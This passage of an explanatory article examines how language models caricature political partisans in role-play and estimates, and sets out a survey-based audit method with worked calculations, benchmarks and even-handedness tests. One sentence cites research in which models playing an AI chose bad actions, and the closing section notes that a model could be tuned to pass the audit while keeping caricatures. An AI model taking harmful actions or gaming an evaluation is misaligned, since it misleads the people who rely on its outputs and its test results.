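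| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | −1.04 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100 | −1.42 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 100 | +0.02 |

The paper attributes these results to stereotypes that override the briefing. It concludes that Gemini, Claude and Llama change in the right direction but five to seven times too much, while GPT-5.1 changes in the wrong direction.

A scoring problem accounts for much of the apparent overreaction. Four of the five statements are critical of opponents, but the fifth is that opponents have good reasons for their views. The published averages treat agreement with all five as hostility. People agreed with the fifth statement much more after the event, by 1.01 points, which canceled out about half of their improvement on the others in those averages. The next table reverses the scores for that statement.

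| Respondents | Hostility before | Hostility after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 6.43 | 5.82 | −0.62 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4.87 | 5.40 | +0.53 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.19 | 4.88 | −1.31 |

Gemini's change is now about twice the human change instead of six and a half times. GPT-5.1's answers still move in the wrong direction, but its personas were less hostile than real people both before and after the briefing. If GPT-5.1 has a stereotype of hostile partisans, it shows only in how its answers changed.

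The test used only five statements, and their wording made a large difference. The statements referred to the other side only as "those people", which may have been clear at the event but is vague in an isolated prompt, especially for the 200 Independents in the sample, who have no obvious opposing party. When the researchers named the party and left out the Independents, the changes shrank to +0.24 for GPT-5.1 and −0.34 for Gemini. They also asked personas about their own party, and Gemini's answers rose by 0.42. The paper interprets this rise as favoritism, but most of the statements are critical, so it seems to mean that Gemini's partisans became harsher on their own side.

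In a control test, the personas read encyclopedia articles about subjects such as pasta, gardening and chess. Hostility fell by 0.75 points in both GPT-5.1 and Gemini, more than it fell in people after a whole event about politics. Placing almost any text before the question evidently changes the answer. Political briefings also had an effect of their own, since the change in hostility was above −0.75 in one model and below it in the other. But simply comparing answers with and without a briefing mixes the effect of the arguments with the effect of a longer prompt.

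The human figures also reflect more than reading, since the voters took part in moderated small groups and heard from competing experts. When the researchers added simulated discussion, GPT-5.1's change fell from +0.50 to +0.17, while Gemini's overreaction grew. The safest conclusion is that these personas do not reliably predict how people change their minds. The test is weaker evidence that the models caricature partisans.

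### Conversations with a simulated opponent

In the studies so far, researchers analyzed what simulated partisans wrote. Lira Luttges and colleagues instead had 3,960 real Democrats and Republicans react to simulated opponents in five preregistered studies, to find out whether talking to a chatbot could replace the conversations with opponents that people avoid. People seem to find the chatbot easier to talk to. On average, they considered three minutes with a real opponent as unpleasant as 9.7 minutes reflecting on their own death, and three minutes with a chatbot as unpleasant as 5.1 minutes of such reflection.

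The conversations made people feel warmer towards the other party. In one study, Democrats who spent ten minutes talking with a simulated Republican about environmental policy rated their warmth towards Republicans at 29 out of 100, compared with 17 for those who debated cats and dogs with a chatbot or played a video game. In another study, 67% of people who had discussed immigration with a simulated opponent chose to talk to a real one, compared with 61% of a control group. The increase in warmth mostly faded. In the largest study, warmth was 9.8 points higher immediately after the chat. A week later it was only 1.0 point higher, which could be due to chance.

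The evidence on accuracy comes from the study of 500 partisans, whose average error in estimating environmental attitudes fell by 0.39 points on a five-point scale after the conversation. The study had no control group, so some people may have just reconsidered their estimates when they answered the same questions a second time.

The simulated opponents gave more extreme survey answers than real ones did, but they may have been milder in conversation. In a later study, a model used to score the messages classified 46% of those from simulated Republicans as contradicting stereotypes. In the study of 500 partisans, only 1.5% of messages reinforced a stereotype.

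For the two studies with five-minute chats, the researchers also rewrote the prompt to tell the chatbot to be warm and self-deprecating, acknowledge what was reasonable about the other side and admit where its own side was wrong. Those studies therefore show how people react to an unusually agreeable political opponent, and are less informative about how models portray parties by default.

Whether a caricature would mislead people depends on what they believed beforehand. If someone moves part of the way towards the chatbot's position,

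new guess = (1 − w) × old guess + w × chatbot's position,

where w is how far they move. On the five-point scale, Democrats guessed that Republicans averaged 2.16. The real average was 3.73 and the chatbot's position was 3.08, so any movement towards the chatbot brought the average guess closer to the truth. Republicans guessed 3.96 for Democrats, whose real average was 4.15, while the chatbot's position was 4.58. Moving a third of the way would have made their average guess almost exactly right, but moving all the way would have more than doubled its error, from 0.19 to 0.43.

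If the simulated Republican had been a stronger caricature, with a position of 1.5, talking to it would have made the average Democrat's estimates less accurate, though the Democrat might still have come to like Republicans more. The Republicans in the study whose estimates improved the most did not warm to Democrats any more than other Republicans did. A friendly caricature could therefore improve people's feelings about a party while worsening their understanding of it, and researchers who measured only warmth would judge it a success.

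### Acting, prompting and post-training

A model could represent a party accurately and still portray its members badly. For example, if a model has learned that 60% of a party's members support a policy, but gives the more likely answer each time it plays one of 100 members, all 100 will support the policy. The deliberation test set the temperature to 0, which makes a model choose its most likely answer, so some loss of variation was almost guaranteed. Models may also treat the party label as the main thing they are meant to convey, much as people do when asked to imitate a group.

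The wording of a persona can exaggerate views before the model adds anything. In their simulated social network, Michailidis and colleagues built personas from a survey in which people rated groups from 0 to 100. The personas said that a person hates any group they rated 10 or less and loves any group they rated 90 or more. The simulated partisans were already polarized when they answered a questionnaire before interacting. Adding non-political tastes to the personas didn't reduce the polarization. Michailidis and colleagues suggest that a survey records people's positions even on issues they hardly care about, while a persona turns every answer into a constant instruction.

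Post-training also affects how models play partisans. In models without post-training, Kang's short prompts produced partisans who were too mild, while Bang's post-trained models made the parties too different. This comparison can't isolate the effect of post-training, because the models and questions also differed. Post-training may also make all characters sound alike. In *Simulating Identity, Propagating Bias* (Sommerauer, Rambelli and Caselli, 2025), six post-trained models wrote short descriptions of people while playing characters such as a conservative or a socialist. The wording changed with the character, but the descriptions remained about as generic as the ordinary assistant's.

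Role-play is therefore more useful for comparing models than for finding out how any one model represents a party. If two models differed only in whether they had trained on caricatures, they would share the same role-play habits, prompts and post-training, so any consistent difference between their simulated party members would come from the caricatures.

Exaggerated role-play could also become a source of synthetic caricatures. *Before You Poll with LLMs* warns that stereotypes in simulated answers may perpetuate themselves if developers use those answers as training data. The same could happen if people post the answers online as the words of real Democrats or Republicans. The posted answers would be synthetic caricatures even if the model that wrote them had never trained on one.

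## How to audit a model's portrayals against representative surveys

An audit compares a model's portrayal of a group with what the group's members say about themselves in a representative survey. Several of the comparisons described so far had flaws, such as combining decades of survey data or counting agreement with a friendly statement as hostility. Auditors can avoid many of these flaws by choosing the group, survey, questions and measures before they see any of the model's answers.

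### The group and the survey

"Democrats" can mean adults who call themselves Democrats, voters registered with the party, or people who voted for its candidates. Any of these definitions works if the survey and the question put to the model both use it. In the 2018 survey of perception gaps, Yudkin and colleagues recorded the views of people who identified as Democrats but asked Republicans to guess the views of "Democratic voters". Some people who identify with a party don't vote, so these groups differ slightly. The question should also give the survey's date, because otherwise the model may describe the party at a different time.

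The American National Election Studies records people's guesses about the parties as well as party members' own views. The Cooperative Election Study is large enough to examine small groups, such as very conservative women. The General Social Survey has repeated many questions since the 1970s, and Pew's American Trends Panel covers many topics in frequent waves. Outside the United States, auditors can use the European Social Survey, Afrobarometer, Latinobarómetro or a national election study, although a small party may have too few supporters in the sample.

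### Weights and sampling error

Some people are easier to reach than others, so pollsters give each respondent a weight. If young men make up 12% of adults but only 6% of respondents, each young man counts double. An auditor who leaves out the weights compares the model with the people who happened to respond, who may differ from the group as a whole.

Even a well-run survey differs from the population by chance. For a simple random sample, the 95% margin of error is

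margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n),

where p is the share who hold the view and n is the number of group members who answered. With 1,000 Democrats and a share of 15%, the margin is 2.2 percentage points. With 100 Democrats, it is 7 points.

Unequal weights make the margin wider. To allow for this, auditors can replace n with the effective sample size:

effective n = (sum of the weights)² ÷ sum of the squared weights.

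If half of the 1,000 Democrats have a weight of 0.5 and the other half 1.5, the effective sample size is 800 and the margin grows to 2.5 points.

The margin of error covers only error due to chance. YouGov, which conducted the 2019 report's survey and conducts the Cooperative Election Study, draws respondents from a panel of volunteers, and this formula doesn't measure how much volunteers differ from everyone else. If a result looks surprising, auditors should check it against a survey that recruited people in another way.

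### Choosing the questions

Both parties need the same questions, unlike in the 2018 survey, or the audit can't show which party the model portrays less accurately.

The questions should also distinguish caricature from hedging. An uncertain model may shift its estimates towards 50%, as people seem to, and turn a true 15% into 35%. This looks like caricature if the view fits the party's image. An audit therefore needs some minority views that run against that image, such as the view among Democrats that abortion should be illegal. Hedging will raise the estimates for these views too, whereas caricature should lower them.

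Auditors should include questions about demands that impostors invented, such as abolishing Father's Day, and about equally odd demands that nobody has promoted. If the model overestimates support only for the impostors' demands, the error can't come from a general tendency to overestimate how common rare views are.

The survey results may also be in the model's training data, as they could have been for GPT-4o-mini in the study by Gong and colleagues. Auditors can avoid this by turning off web search and using either newly commissioned questions or results published after the model's training cutoff. Rewording an old question helps less, since the model may still reproduce roughly how people answered it. Auditors can also compare old and new questions, because a model that is accurate only on the old ones has probably memorized polls.

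### Asking in several forms

An audit should ask for the model's portrayal in four ways:

- the share of the group that agrees with a statement
- the full distribution of answers
- an open description of what the group believes
- answers in the role of a group member, repeated many times.

A model can do well on one of these and badly on another. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) compared the second and fourth on a divergence measure where 0 means the model's distribution is identical to people's. On the General Social Survey, asking for a distribution scored 0.011 to 0.023, and asking for single answers scored 0.056 to 0.090. The difference was larger on the World Values Survey. In the study by Gong and colleagues, role-play understated the standard deviation of people's answers ten times as much as direct estimates overstated it. Role-play also took 33,600 requests, 20 for each combination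 of question and group, while a direct estimate takes one.

Role-play still belongs in an audit because people use it, and it can produce caricatures even when the model's estimates are accurate. Open descriptions matter even more, since they are what most users see, but they rarely contain a number. Auditors can get one by showing each description to readers who don't know the survey result and asking what share of the group they think holds the view. If a model writes that "Democrats distrust the police" and readers take this to mean 60% of Democrats, auditors can compare that figure with the survey.

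Another model could do the reading more cheaply, but it might reproduce the misperception the audit is meant to detect. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) used a model to sort free-text answers into survey categories. The model's agreement with an expert was 0.66, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That is good enough for comparing averages but could easily hide a small error.

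### Varying the wording

Small changes to a prompt can alter the results substantially. In *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive*, Fuentes-Jofre and Candia (2026) gave models the profiles of 3,268 adults in Chile, France and Brazil, then had the models choose between pairs of policy proposals that those adults had already compared. Swapping the order of the two proposals changed 12% to 31% of the models' choices.

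Each profile gave the person's position on a left-right scale as a number, without explaining the scale. In Chile, one model's simulated left and right tended to divide over the proposals in the opposite way to real people, with a correlation of −0.44. When the researchers added that the ends of the scale meant "extreme left" and "extreme right", the correlation rose to 0.41. An auditor who used only the first prompt would have concluded that the model confused the Chilean left with the right, when it had probably misread the scale. However, the labels did not make the simulated people more varied, and those in Chile became even more alike.

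Wording doesn't always matter this much. Aldahoul and colleagues repeated their tests of 43 models with different instructions and shuffled answers, and their main conclusions held.

Auditors should at least reverse the order of the answers, label both ends of every scale and try several names for the group. Suppose five wordings give estimates of 28%, 33%, 35%, 38% and 41%, which average 35%. If we treat these wordings as a random sample of the possible ones, the 95% margin is about 6 points, roughly twice the survey's margin for 1,000 respondents. The audit should report both margins and the exact model version.

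### A worked example

In the 2018 survey, 15% of Democrats agreed that most police are bad people. Suppose a model estimates 35%. The simplest measure is the signed error:

signed error = model's figure − survey's figure = 35 − 15 = +20 points.

This is about nine times the survey's margin of error, which is 2.2 points for 1,000 respondents, so sampling chance can't explain it. The next step is to compare the model with people.

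| Who is estimating | Estimated share of Democrats | Signed error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Invented model | 35% | +20 |
| Independents | 46% | +31 |
| Republicans | 52% | +37 |
| Devoted Conservatives, the most conservative of More in Common's seven segments | 61% | +46 |

The model's error is just over half as large as the Republicans'. The model could have learned this much exaggeration from sincere opponents, so the error alone is not evidence of synthetic caricature.

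The survey offered only two answers, so comparing full distributions requires another invented example. Suppose people could choose among four answers, and the model both estimated the distribution of answers and role-played 100 Democrats.

| Answer | Survey | Model's estimate | Model's role-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly agree | 5% | 10% | 0% |
| Somewhat agree | 10% | 25% | 90% |
| Somewhat disagree | 30% | 35% | 10% |
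| Strongly disagree | 55% | 30% | 0% |

Total variation distance is the share of answers that would have to change for the two distributions to match:

total variation distance = ½ × sum of |model's share − survey's share| over all answers.

This measure is 25% for the estimate and 80% for the role-play, but it treats a move from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" the same as a move to the next answer. Wasserstein distance also counts how many steps each answer has to move. The calculation adds up the model's and the survey's shares separately from the top of the table downwards, takes the difference between the two running totals at each boundary between answers, and sums the absolute differences. The result is 0.50 steps per person for the estimate and 1.35 for the role-play.

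Neither distance reveals whether the model makes a group too uniform. For that, score the answers from 1 to 4 and calculate

variance ratio = variance of the model's answers ÷ variance of the members' answers.

A ratio below 1 means the model understates disagreement within the group. Here the ratio is 1.27 for the estimate, so the model slightly overstates how much Democrats disagree when it describes them. For the role-play it is 0.12, which means the model portrays Democrats as nearly identical.

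Now suppose that 5% of Republicans agree with the statement and the model estimates 3%, an error of −2 points. Two calculations compare the parties:

difference in accuracy = |error for Democrats| − |error for Republicans| = 20 − 2 = 18 points

stretch = error for Democrats − error for Republicans = 20 − (−2) = 22 points.

The model is 18 points less accurate about Democrats than about Republicans, and it widens the gap between the parties by 22 points, from 10 to 32. The audit needs both figures because a model that exaggerates both parties equally is equally accurate about each but can still widen the gap considerably. With 1,000 respondents from each party, the survey gives the widening a margin of error of about 2.6 points.

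Averages over many questions can hide errors. Aldahoul and colleagues found that models looked moderate overall because strongly partisan positions on different topics canceled out. Overestimates and underestimates can cancel in the same way, so an audit should also report the average size of the errors and give results by topic. On 100 questions, about five errors would exceed the survey's 95% margin of error by chance even if the model gave the true figure every time.

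### Existing benchmarks

Several public datasets pair survey questions with the answers of different groups. OpinionQA, which Santurkar and colleagues released in 2023, has about 500 questions from Pew's American panel. GlobalOpinionQA draws on the World Values Survey and Pew's international surveys. SubPOP is larger, with 3,362 questions from Pew and the General Social Survey.

In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) built SubPOP and estimated how accurate a perfect model could look. They repeatedly resampled the survey's respondents and measured how far the resulting distributions were from the originals, which gave an average Wasserstein distance of 0.031 on OpinionQA. Spreading answers evenly over the options gave 0.178, and the best result from prompting alone, with Llama 3 70B, was 0.138. Prompting therefore closed only about a quarter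 of the gap between an even spread and the best achievable score.

SimBench combines 20 datasets, including OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA, with participants from more than 130 countries. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, applied survey weights where they were available and scored models by their improvement on an even spread. In simplified form,

score = 100 × (1 − model's distance ÷ even spread's distance),

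using total variation distance. In the worked example, the even spread's distance from the survey is 35%, so the estimate scores 29 and the role-play scores −129. The best of the 45 models tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, averaged 40.8, and ten models scored below zero. Models did worst on groups defined by religion or ideology. Instruction tuning improved their results on questions where people mostly agreed but worsened them where people were divided, as members of a party often are.

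Larger models generally scored better on SimBench, but newer and stronger models aren't necessarily more accurate in every test, so an audit of one model can't replace an audit of its successor. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) had models simulate participants in 15 social science studies. A smaller Qwen model matched people's answers more closely than three frontier models did, and in one study the three frontier models' answers didn't vary at all within an experimental condition.

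These benchmarks are a good source of questions and code, but their main scores don't show the direction of errors. A model that portrays Democrats as too radical can score the same as one that portrays them as too moderate. Auditors looking for caricature would need to calculate signed errors from the same data.

### Tests of even-handedness

Developers have published their own political tests since 2025, but these mostly measure how a model treats political viewpoints. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of prompts, each pair approaching a topic from opposing sides. Another model judges whether the two answers are equally helpful, detailed and well supported. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 Maverick 66%. The test also records how often a model acknowledges opposing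 views or refuses to answer.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) reports results on about 500 questions, covering 100 topics from five political angles. A model checks the answers for five problems: dismissing the user's views, amplifying them, expressing political opinions as its own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. OpenAI found about 30% less bias in its GPT-5 models than in earlier ones, and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of real ChatGPT responses showed any bias.

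A model could pass both tests while caricaturing both parties. It might write two equally fluent essays, one claiming that most Democrats want open borders and the other that most Republicans deny that racism exists. Conversely, a model that writes much better essays for one side could still report the poll results perfectly. Accurate portrayals may also look uneven, because an extreme view can be common in one party and rare in the other.

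One of OpenAI's test questions is "Why are conservatives opposed to immigrants coming from the southern border?" A polite, balanced answer could explain conservative concerns about crime and wages without questioning whether most conservatives hold this view. An audit of portrayals would check what share of conservatives the answer implies hold it, and compare that share with a survey.

Anthropic's stated aims come closer to accuracy. The company wants Claude to pass the "Ideological Turing Test", which means describing each side's views in a way that side would recognize and support. But a model could pass this test and still misrepresent how common a view is. For example, a Democrat who wants to abolish the immigration agency ICE might approve of a model's argument for doing so, but the model could still wrongly imply that nearly all Democrats agree, when 47% did in the 2018 survey.

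### What rules and policies require

The closest thing to a legal requirement in the United States applies only to models that federal agencies buy. The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) tells agencies to put two principles into their contracts: "truth-seeking", which means answering factual questions truthfully and acknowledging uncertainty, and "ideological neutrality", which means not manipulating answers in favor of an ideology. Agencies had to update their procurement policies by March 11, 2026, and the Department of Energy (2026) has issued a document on applying the rules to its own purchases.

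Neutrality is fairly close to even-handedness. Accurate portrayal arguably falls under truth-seeking, since the share of Democrats who hold a view is a fact, but the memo doesn't require anyone to test whether portrayals are accurate. Vendors must supply a usage policy, a summary of the model, system or data, resources for users, and a way to report violations. Agencies may also ask for the results of bias tests, such as a test with paired prompts like Anthropic's. National security systems are exempt, and the memo expires in December 2027 unless the office extends it.

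Developers' own policies also focus on even-handedness. According to Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), Claude's constitution, which sets out how the company wants Claude to behave, includes the principle of treating political viewpoints with equal depth and rigor. Anthropic tests for this before each launch, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 95% and Sonnet 4.6 scored 96%. The company is also working with three outside organizations on a broader review that includes political conversations. Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's published tests compare a model's claims about a party with survey answers.

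### From an error to its cause

An audit can establish that a model exaggerates, but finding the cause requires further comparisons. The easiest is to compare a model before and after post-training. Grief-Albert and colleagues did this with three pairs of open models, using 59 questions about the economy from a 2019 Pew survey. The groups they studied included Democrats, Republicans, and very liberal and very conservative people.

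In role-play, the differences between groups were about 70% of their real size before post-training and twice their real size afterwards. The matched pairs are stronger evidence about post-training than comparing Kang's results with Bang's, which came from different models and questions. If caricatures in web text were the main cause of exaggerated role-play, we might expect exaggeration before post-training too.

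This doesn't rule out caricature. A model without post-training may have learned an exaggerated picture of a party but follow its assigned role too loosely to express it. The prompts also differed, since one version continued an interview transcript and the other followed an instruction. Direct estimates would be a better way to study the effects of pretraining. Post-trained models were generally more accurate at these, but Grief-Albert and colleagues measured distances, which don't show whether the earlier versions made the parties too extreme.

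A second approach is to compare models whose training data end at different dates. Suppose a caricature spreads in 2025. A model trained on text up to 2024 estimates support for the invented demand at 8%, and its successor estimates 20%. If estimates on similar questions without a caricature rose by 4 points, the remaining increase is

(20 − 8) − 4 = 8 points.

Surveys from both dates would show whether real support had also changed. But successive models differ in size, filtering and post-training as well as in their data. A cleaner test would continue training two copies of the same open model, one on text from before the caricature spread and the other on text from afterwards.

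When the training data are public, researchers can also search them for the claim, estimate its share of the text about the group and trace some of the authors. If a model can complete a distinctive sentence from a hoax, it was probably trained on the hoax or a copy, though this doesn't show that the hoax changed the model's estimates.

The most convincing test would be to retrain an open model without the suspect text. Tice and colleagues did this with text about AI systems, and the resulting model chose bad actions less often when playing an AI. No comparable test of political caricature seems to exist, just as nobody seems to have run the opposite experiment of adding caricatures. It would need at least three versions of the model:

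| Version | Text removed | What it controls for |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | Provides the baseline error |
| Filtered | Suspected caricatures of the party | Tests whether the error shrinks |
| Randomly filtered | The same amount of other text about the party | The effect of having less text about the party |

If the error shrinks only in the filtered version, the suspect text contributed to it. To attribute the error to *synthetic* caricature, researchers would also have to identify fabricated text correctly, because a filter that removed extreme statements would remove those of sincere radicals too.

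### Objections to using surveys

Survey answers are an imperfect record of what people believe. In one sample in the *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026), people who saw the same question twice gave the same answer only about 73% of the time. Careless answers can inflate support for rare views, as in polls on political violence, which hides some of a model's exaggeration. If people deliberately conceal their views, a model could look more exaggerated than it is. But the invented model's 35% would be correct only if almost a quarter of the Democrats who disagreed that most police are bad were hiding their real opinion. Auditors who suspect this can use a list experiment, in which people report only how many statements on a list they agree with, so nobody can tell which ones.

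Opinions also change. The police question dates from 2018, before the murder of George Floyd and the protests of 2020, so a model that gives a higher figure today might be reflecting a real shift. Including the year in the question helps, but models may not distinguish between years. Grief-Albert and colleagues raise this problem with their own study, which compared answers from 2019 with models trained on text up to 2024 or 2025. The best solution is a survey conducted around the time of the audit, although the model's training data will always be somewhat older.

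A different criticism is that a party is not only its average voter but also its politicians, activists and platform, and someone who asks what Republicans want may mean any of these. This is a good reason to specify the group being audited, and to use other records for groups other than voters. For politicians, auditors could use votes in Congress, which Aldahoul and colleagues collected for 1,327 legislators. Voters remain important because statements about "Democrats" or "Republicans" influence what people think of their neighbors and colleagues.

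Finally, developers could train their models to pass the audit. After Suh and colleagues trained Llama 3 70B on SubPOP's Pew questions, its distance from people's answers on OpinionQA fell from 0.138 to 0.094. The model also improved on the General Social Survey, which a different organization runs and which was not in the training data. Such training can therefore make a model better informed about groups in general, which would be a good result of an audit. But a developer might correct the percentages and leave the caricatures in conversation and role-play. Auditors can reduce this risk by keeping some questions secret, replacing them regularly, and giving open descriptions as much weight as numerical estimates.
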